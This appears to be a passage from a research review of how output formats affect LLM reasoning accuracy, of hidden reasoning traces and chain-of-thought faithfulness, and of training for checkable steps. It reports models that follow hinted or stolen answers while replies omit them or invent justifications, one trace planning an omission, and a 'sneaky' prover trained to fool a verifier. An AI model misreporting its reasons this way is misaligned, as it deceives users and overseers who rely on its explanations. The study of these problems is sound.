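| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
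| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

When Lee and colleagues compared identical prompts on the open-weight models, the format instruction lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, about 70% of the total loss, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of replies in a valid format from 56% to 92% but did not produce more correct answers.

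Enforcing a format through the decoder can still make answers much less accurate. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, but less than 3 when the prompt only asked for XML. Instead of solving a problem, it sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON. The decoder's effect may also depend on how a model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that involved generating text.

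The instruction may matter partly because it changes the length of the reply. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all replies. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. A format can also help by making a model reason when it otherwise would not. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form replies were guesses with no reasoning, and requiring a reasoning field prevented such guesses.

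### Long schemas and hard problems

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no points in Lee and colleagues' experiments but lost 36 in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), which used a much longer *schema*, the description of the fields a reply must contain. The model had to restate and classify the problem, list the known and unknown values, and describe its strategy and likely pitfalls. For each step, it had to give a number, description, operation, inputs, result, unit and check. At the end, it had to propose another way to verify the answer.

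A long schema requires more content as well as a particular notation. To separate their effects, Fan wrote a third prompt to request the same content in ordinary prose under section headings. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

| Model | Chain of thought | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
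| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score fell by 8 points with the extra content and by another 28 when that content was put in JSON. Most of this drop came from replies running out of space. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. Of the 49 replies that the limit cut short, 45 were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, 4.7 points below its chain-of-thought score.

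GPT-4o-mini's loss has a different cause. None of its JSON replies reached the limit, and raising the limit changed its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for the same capacity, so a model does worse when a problem already uses most of that capacity. This fits GPT-4o-mini, but accuracy alone does not show a model's spare capacity, since Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same without JSON. Fan points instead to reasoning length. On problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665.

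The result for Sonnet is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the JSON condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic served the model, but Sonnet's scores stayed stable in the other conditions Fan repeated, so the format may have mattered.

A stronger model can lose accuracy on harder problems. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with the JSON schema. With JSON, it missed ten problems it had solved without it, and solved three it had missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it replies, the JSON score was 94.7%.

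The kind of error also matters to someone checking the steps. Fan classified 81 cases in which a model solved a problem with a chain of thought but failed with JSON. The most common fault, in 30 cases, was missing reasoning, the error that Park and colleagues' readers were least likely to notice.

### When the format leaves no room to reason

Developers often connect a model to other software through *function calling*, in which the model fills in the inputs to a function that a program then runs. If the developer forces a function call, the model may write only those inputs. Forcing the call reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the hard MATH problems from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model rarely made it and scored 57%. The drop therefore came mainly from the lack of space for reasoning rather than from the notation.

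An instruction about style can also make answers worse if it puts the answer first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials when a short prompt told it to describe the situation, task, action and result in order. When the same instruction was part of a working product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

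Jo blames directions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to begin with its conclusion. In one reply, the model first recommended walking, then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash. But the long prompt also differed in many other ways, and with the first profile the model never mentioned that the car had to be there. The experiment shows that a reasoning template can fail inside a longer prompt, but one question is not enough to establish that putting the conclusion first caused the failure.

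### Why one study found almost no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks, with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. They varied both the format and the wording of the instructions to see which changed the answers. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance thresholds. The format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about one such result at 5% and two at 10%. One of the significant effects was a gain, from 94.0% to 97.7% with YAML.

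A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the format made no difference. On a set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% with free-form output and 33% with JSON, but the difference was not significant and so counted as no effect. Still, scores did not generally fall when a format was required. On GSM8K, for example, they were 95.4% with free-form output and 95.1% with JSON.

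Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with the two studies that found losses. Their schema had only two fields, for reasoning and the answer, and several of the tasks were easy for GPT-4o. Fan found no significant effect on GSM8K for any model, even with the long schema. On the hard MATH problems, GPT-4o did about as well with one reasoning field (58.7%) as with a plain chain of thought (56.3%). Lee and colleagues used similarly simple schemas and found losses, but mainly in open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues likewise found more effects in small models, in 7 of 24 scenarios.

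How much a fixed structure worsens answers therefore seems to depend on the model, the difficulty of the problem, how much the schema requires and whether the model has room to reason. Difficulty alone is not enough to worsen them, since GPT-4o showed no significant loss on Yuan and colleagues' hardest tasks.

A fixed structure can even improve answers if it suits the problem. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B had to decide which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Writing down a causal graph in a fixed format before answering raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken claims, by 9.0 points on average. An extra round of free-text analysis lowered the score. When the researchers swapped in a different graph, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the graph.

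### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If accuracy drops because models reason and format at the same time, separating the two should restore it. Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely, then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting the models think before a single formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11. The two-call method therefore lowered accuracy less often, but it used about twice as many tokens.

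*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to combine free reasoning with a fixed output format in one call. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the decoder enforces the format from that point on.

Fan tested a prompt with a thinking phase followed by a formatting phase. It raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for a chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. Separating the phases therefore recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost relative to a chain of thought, and about 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

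These figures probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because the two-phase prompt also used a much shorter schema, with only a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. In another of Fan's experiments, a schema of about that size brought Haiku to 86.0% and GPT-4o-mini to 47.1% without a separate thinking phase. The shorter schema might explain Haiku's whole recovery. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for separating the two tasks because they kept the format the same.

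Today's reasoning models already write a trace before they reply, so a format that applies only to the reply should harm their answers less than it harmed those of models tested without thinking in these studies. But the reviewer may see a rewritten version of the reasoning, which may not be faithful to the original trace. Rewriting can also make checking harder, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' raters on GSM8K.

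### What do numbered steps cost?

A numbered list is much less demanding than JSON. It has no brackets to close or field names to remember, and one badly formatted line does not make the rest unreadable. Models also often number their steps without being asked. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a model labelled its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on in 64.5% of replies when the prompt only told it to think step by step. Tam and colleagues illustrate free-form output with a GPT-3.5 reply that is a numbered list. The free-form scores in these studies therefore include many numbered solutions.

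No published experiment seems to have measured how numbering alone affects accuracy. Fan's comparison of schemas comes closest. It included one schema with a single reasoning field and another with a field for the approach and a list of numbered steps, each with a calculation and a result. The table shows accuracy on the same 100 hard MATH problems, from a separate set of runs.

| Model | Chain of thought | One reasoning field | Numbered steps | Long schema |
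|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Three of the models did about as well with numbered steps as with a plain chain of thought, but GPT-4o-mini scored 12 points lower. All four did worse with numbered steps than with a single reasoning field. The numbering may not be the cause, because the same version also split each step into fields and asked for an approach. A model that has to put every calculation in its own field may leave out useful remarks, such as a doubt about an earlier step.

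Lee and colleagues' Markdown format was even lighter, with one heading for the reasoning and another for the answer. Asking the open-weight models to use it lowered their average accuracy from 61.5% to 58.6%, while asking for JSON lowered it to 56.4%. If requiring two headings can lower accuracy by about 3 points, requiring a list of steps might too, at least for smaller models. The evidence gives little reason to expect numbering to make stronger models less accurate.

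Additional fields need more justification, because a field that neither the reader nor the model uses only takes up space. Most of the fields in Fan's long schema, such as units, checks and a second method, look like things a reviewer might want. But Schröppel's labelled steps made replies longer without helping people judge them.

### Does asking for steps still improve the answer?

On some tasks, step-by-step prompting barely improves accuracy. *To CoT or not to CoT?* analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

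Models now often reason without being asked, which makes the benefit of step-by-step reasoning harder to measure. Ariel and colleagues therefore compared step-by-step replies with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked for only the final answer. For the other, they wrote the start of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max scored 16.0 points higher on competition mathematics when prompted to work step by step than when researchers forced it to answer directly. It scored only 2.7 points higher than when they simply asked for the answer. Written reasoning still helps this model a great deal, but asking for it adds little accuracy because the model usually writes out its reasoning anyway.

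The same is true of a prompt that doesn't mention reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models GSM8K problems with no instruction about showing their work, practically every reply ran past 16 tokens. When Yeom and colleagues told a diffusion model only how its reply should end, 96.4% of replies contained reasoning, with a median length of 277 tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the median to 284. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points with one method of generating text and rose by 1.2 and 2.8 points with two others.

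Other kinds of prompting may still help reasoning models. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that worked examples improved their results and reduced overthinking. On two difficult datasets, accuracy tended to rise with the number of reasoning steps but fall with the number of tokens. This happened because the models sometimes reflected at great length within a single step, so a longer trace is not necessarily more thorough.

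Reasoning can also make replies much longer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1%, but the average number of tokens per question rose from 1,943 to 8,728, or about 280 extra tokens for each percentage point gained. Many of the replies without thinking probably contained reasoning too, given their length.

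Users can shorten the reasoning without losing much accuracy. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), some prompts cut the reasoning by up to 60% compared with "think step by step". Telling GPT-4o to write only numbers, or to ignore grammar, roughly halved the length and worked about as well as asking it to be concise. But the shorter version may be harder to review. "144, 108, 36, 16" contains every result in the correct bakery solution, yet a reader has to work out what each number counts before checking any of them.

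## Is a derivation enough if the model did not reach its answer that way?

Developers can require a format for the reply, but a reasoning model does much of its reasoning before the reply begins. Users of the leading commercial models see only a summary of that reasoning, a derivation the model writes afterwards, or the answer alone.

### What users can see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google explain in their developer documentation what they reveal of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. The newest models return no readable reasoning by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. The full trace comes back encrypted so that software can pass it back to the model on the next turn.

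Asking a model to include its hidden reasoning in the reply may not work either, because several current models may refuse. They still write ordinary worked solutions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and Claude replies using the Euclidean algorithm (repeated division).

OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and sends a summary only if the developer asks for one. The summary may not help a reviewer much. In an example from the documentation, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward, gives the answer as Paris, and mentions adding a hint of the city's charm to the reply.

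Google's models return summaries of their reasoning if the developer turns on a setting, according to *Gemini thinking*. The Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, adds that some kinds of reasoning, such as images, may come without a text summary.

Open-weight models are different because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how others who host the company's open-weight models can return the raw trace, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this.

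Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict how customers can reuse encrypted traces, partly to prevent *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic also mentions that traces can contain private information. These restrictions leave reviewers less material to check. *When the Chain Breaks* criticizes chat products for summarizing or hiding steps, because this removes context readers need to verify the reasoning.

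### What the reply leaves out

Hiding the trace would matter less if the reply gave the same reasons. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared traces with replies in 12 open-weight models. He took the 10,506 cases from his earlier hint study in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched the trace and the reply separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

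| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace does not mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The traces mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases, and the replies mentioned it in 32.8%. In more than half of all cases, someone who read only the reply would miss an influence visible in the trace. This gap varied widely between models.

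| Model | Cases | Only the trace mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
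| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies mentioned the hint. A model that rarely mentions hints anywhere will have a low figure in the table even if it is not open with its users. Seed-1.6-Flash, for example, had the lowest overall rate of mentioning hints in Young's earlier study.

The results also varied with the kind of hint. The trace mentioned the hint but the reply did not in 72.2% of cases where the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, 62.7% where it was a stolen answer key, and 38.7% where it was a professor's opinion. Both the trace and the reply mentioned the professor's opinion in another 58.8% of the cases that used it.

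These figures are weaker evidence about written derivations than they seem. When Young read more than 60 cases, he found that most omissions in the models with the highest rates came from single-letter replies. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. It then chose to follow the answer key, which gave C, and replied only "C". The user gets no explanation rather than a false one. Young does not report how often replies that included some reasoning mentioned the hint, which a reviewer of derivations would need to know.

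The word search probably exaggerates the gap as well, because Young's list includes common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short reply. About 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's outputs also reached a length limit, which left some replies incomplete and may have cut off a mention of the hint.

Some of the longer replies did mislead. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, Step-3.5-Flash cited "the given information" without revealing that this was a stolen answer key. DeepSeek-R1's reply to the same question was more misleading. Its trace stated that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. But its reply defended option D with an argument that appeared nowhere in the trace, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine and so fewer minerals build up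 on the catheter.

### Sound or faithful

Two of DeepSeek-R1's replies, together with two hypothetical answers to Anthropic's division problem, show the four possible combinations of soundness and faithfulness.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by repeated division and writes out those divisions. | DeepSeek-R1 picks a wrong answer and explains that the professor's emphasis on it overrides an inconsistency. |
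| Unfaithful | A model copies the answer, 21, from a note in the prompt and writes out the same divisions without mentioning the note. | DeepSeek-R1 picks the hinted answer about catheters and makes up a medical reason for it. |

The labels for DeepSeek-R1 assume that its trace is a better guide to its reasons than its reply is. This is reasonable when the trace discusses the hint, but Young points out that the trace is also generated text, not a direct record of the computation.

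The two sound replies look the same on the page:

> 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
> 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
> 147 = 7 × 21

A derivation or proof can show that an answer is right, however the model found it, as long as the reader or a proof-checking program can verify every step. For example, dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, and any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 147. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is therefore the same as that of 462 and 147, and, by the same reasoning, as that of 147 and 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the answer is 21. A reader who checks these steps knows that the answer is right, even if the model copied it.

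The answer's origin becomes relevant again if the check is unreliable. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones after reading the derivations. If a share r of the answers are right to begin with, the chance that an accepted answer is right is:

0.9r / [0.9r + 0.3(1 − r)]

If the model normally gets 90% of such problems right, an accepted answer is right about 96% of the time. If the model copied its answers from notes that are right only half the time, an accepted answer is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who never accepted a wrong answer would not need to know about the notes, because every accepted answer would be right. But reviewers miss many errors in practice, so they have some reason to care where even a mathematical answer came from.

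### When the deciding reason is missing

Suppose a model recommends hiring Ana instead of Ben because she has more experience and better references. Both reasons are true and relevant, but they don't settle the question as the three divisions do. Ben may have better qualifications and speak a language the company needs, and a model could have used those facts to recommend him. The recommendation depends on how much weight the model gives each fact.

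If Ben's age decided the model's choice, a reviewer who checks Ana's experience and references will find nothing wrong. The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how unstated information can nudge the choices a model makes as it reasons, and the result can still sound plausible and have no obvious logical gaps. In the hiring example, the model would only have to emphasize Ana's strengths and leave out Ben's.

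*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps, and unfaithful if the prompt can also influence it directly, even when the steps seem sufficient to support the answer. Direct influence is harmless in the greatest common divisor example because the steps prove the answer anyway, but the employer needs to know whether Ben's age directly influenced the hiring recommendation.

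The subject matters less than whether the listed reasons settle the answer. A diagnosis that rests on a conclusive laboratory test is close to a calculation, because a doctor can check the result and what it implies. A diagnosis based on several vague symptoms, or a judgment about whether a patient's cancer will return, is closer to the hiring recommendation. A doctor can confirm that every listed symptom is present and still not know whether the model relied on something else, such as the patient's sex or a colleague's remark in the notes.

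Researchers in some of these fields are especially likely to treat written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI (38%) and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems (63%) did this, compared with 24% of all papers sampled.

### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

A trace that leaves some things out may still contain what a reader is looking for, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Young cites the post and considers his own results evidence for it, since the traces mentioned the hint far more often than the replies did. A reader of one GPT-OSS-120B trace would even have found a plan to leave out of the reply that option D was false, "to avoid confusion".

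But the most important cases are those in which a model has a reason to leave something out, and the models in Young's study may have had little reason to leave hints out of their traces. Young suggests that the gap comes from training. Developers often reward only the final answer, so models may learn to write tidy replies without any pressure to tidy their traces. If he is right, the high rate of mentions shows what traces contain when models are under no pressure to hide anything there, and is weak evidence about models that are. Even in Young's data, neither the trace nor the reply mentioned the hint in 11.8% of cases.

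*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* partly answers this objection. It argues that nudged reasoning may lead to some harmful behaviour but does not allow complex scheming, presumably because the model has to write down the many steps of a complicated plan. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, who read traces to look for misconduct as well as to check answers. It doesn't help the employer, because a model can prefer Ana to Ben without a complicated plan. The employer probably can't read a commercial model's trace anyway.

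### Explanations that predict what a model will do

If an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help a reader predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted an alternative to the hint test that would still work on newer models.

In one study, 18 models answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a question about a similar person, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The two people came from real datasets and differed in at most two characteristics. The study used 7,000 such pairs of questions, including some moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

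The researchers scored the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would close 0.09 of the 0.30 gap to perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with actual gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

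An explanation that helps people predict a model's answers may not give the model's own reasons. For example, a sensible account of heart disease might help anyone predict how a competent model will answer. To test this possibility, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
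|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. However, explanations from models that had no part in the decision produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might give for that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes models' explanations of themselves as unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Mayne and colleagues' results leave room for introspection to contribute a few percentage points at most.

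*From Plausible to Actionable* also warns against judging faithfulness from single runs, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues used one answer per question in their main experiment, so a chance change of answer would count against the explanation. They checked for this by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have gained only 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%. Chance therefore explains some of the shortfall but probably not most of it.

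Some explanations are also misleading, which the average gain does not show. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the same principle would again have meant continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who read only GPT-5.2's first explanation would have seen a reasonable principle and no mention of gender.

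The objection about models with something to leave out therefore applies here too, and the evidence on it is mixed. The gain was smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. But when the models predicted people's incomes, changing the person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, while changing the level of education made them 1.4 or 1.6 times as common (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty putting complicated judgments into words and are not hiding social bias.

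That may be right for incomes, but the result would look the same if the models had hardly used race, sex or age. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that an average cannot guarantee good behaviour in the worst cases. Even without such an incentive, a rate like Claude Opus 4.5's would mean about 13 highly misleading explanations in every 200. To find them, an employer would have to ask again with the suspected reason changed, as the researchers did with the pedestrians.

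## Can models be made to write steps that are easier to check?

Developers mostly train models to give correct answers and to write replies that people prefer. Zhu and colleagues examined whether this also makes the steps easier to check. They followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through four stages. The base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example replies, train it to favour the better of two replies (preference training) and finish it for release. At each stage, three other models judged the answers, and their judgments were used to calculate a v_bal score. Guessing would score 0.5.

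The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K. The last four columns give the share of verdicts that were correct after raters read the steps, split by whether the raters had judged the answer correctly without the steps.

| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers, misjudged before | Wrong answers, judged correctly before | Right answers, misjudged before | Right answers, judged correctly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
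| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Fine-tuned | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference-trained | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

Accuracy rose by 56 points. In Zhu and colleagues' figures, v_bal also rose, by 0.05 to 0.13 from base to final release in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, although they describe it as stagnant. Most of the rise in v_bal came with the first fine-tuning. Nearly all of it came from raters becoming much better at accepting right answers, while their record on wrong answers was mixed.

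Preference training made wrong answers harder to catch. Across both models and four benchmarks, raters caught fewer wrong answers after this stage in 14 of the 16 groups compared. They also accepted more right answers in 14 of 16 groups. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training polishes every reply and removes the awkward passages that would have revealed an error. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported a similar result with human judges, finding that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more persuasive.

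Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the questions. Preference training roughly halved Tulu's wrong answers on GSM8K, and the questions it still got wrong were probably harder, which may have made them harder for the raters too. Comparing only the questions that a model got wrong at both stages would separate the two effects.

### Do stronger models write steps that are easier to check?

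Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
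| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

The pattern is clear on GSM8K, but on MATH500 Llama 4 Maverick has the best score, with an accuracy of 90%. The lowest scores also depend heavily on a few wrong answers. With 200 questions per benchmark, a model with 98% accuracy gets about four wrong, and those four determine half of its score. If the answer key is mistaken on one or two of them, a rater who accepts a sound solution is counted as fooled.

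The score also varies for the same model. The final version of Tulu scores 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on GSM8K in three of the paper's tables. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little. But the gap of more than 0.1 on GSM8K between the three least accurate models and the other four is probably real.

Choosing the best of several replies didn't reliably help either. When Llama 3.1 8B generated five replies and picked the one it rated most likely to be correct, its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 4 points and v_bal fell by 0.05. For Tulu, accuracy rose by almost 9 points and v_bal hardly changed.

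### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied this kind of training to a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

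Sullivan and Koller (2026) explain why this can happen in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. Fine-tuning on examples penalizes a model for departing from the example text. But a reward for the answer alone gives the same credit to any text that leads to the right answer, so the model isn't penalized when its reasoning departs from ordinary language. A mild case is a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Sullivan and Koller found more of this drift when a model had to learn a task it could not already do.

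They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may cost accuracy. The proof doesn't establish that much. They define drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(reasoning, answer | x) ‖ π(reasoning, answer | x) )

where P describes human text, π describes the model, and KL measures how far apart the two are. Because the definition includes the answer, a model can drift without changing a word of its reasoning. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that human text gives the right one 90% of the time. A model that copies human reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14. At 99.99% the drift is 0.60, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty.

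Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the result. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on problems people usually get wrong and then gave the right answer, its words would have to mean something different from what people mean by them. But a model could also write correct reasoning that few people would think of and any expert could follow. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero provide better, practical evidence of a tradeoff. They found that penalizing the model for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

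### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions checkable by making a weak model's score part of the reward. Their method is a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a *verifier*, which scores them. The verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. It should write correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role, and in both roles it should get a high score from the verifier.

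Each round has the same steps:

1. The prover writes several solutions to problems with known answers, some right and some wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They train the prover, in both roles, to earn high scores from this verifier.
4. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, then begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

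In the bakery problem, the sneaky prover might write that three quarters of 144 is 112 and finish with 12. If the verifier gives this solution a high score, the next round uses it to train the verifier as an example of a wrong answer. The same trick should then fail, so the sneaky prover has to find another. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier still accepts after this training.

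The reward for a solution depends on V′, its score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- V′ if the score is above average and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if the score is above average and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if the score is average or below

A helpful prover is penalized most for a wrong solution that the verifier scores as very convincing. Ordinary preference training penalizes such a solution only if the person comparing the replies notices the mistake.

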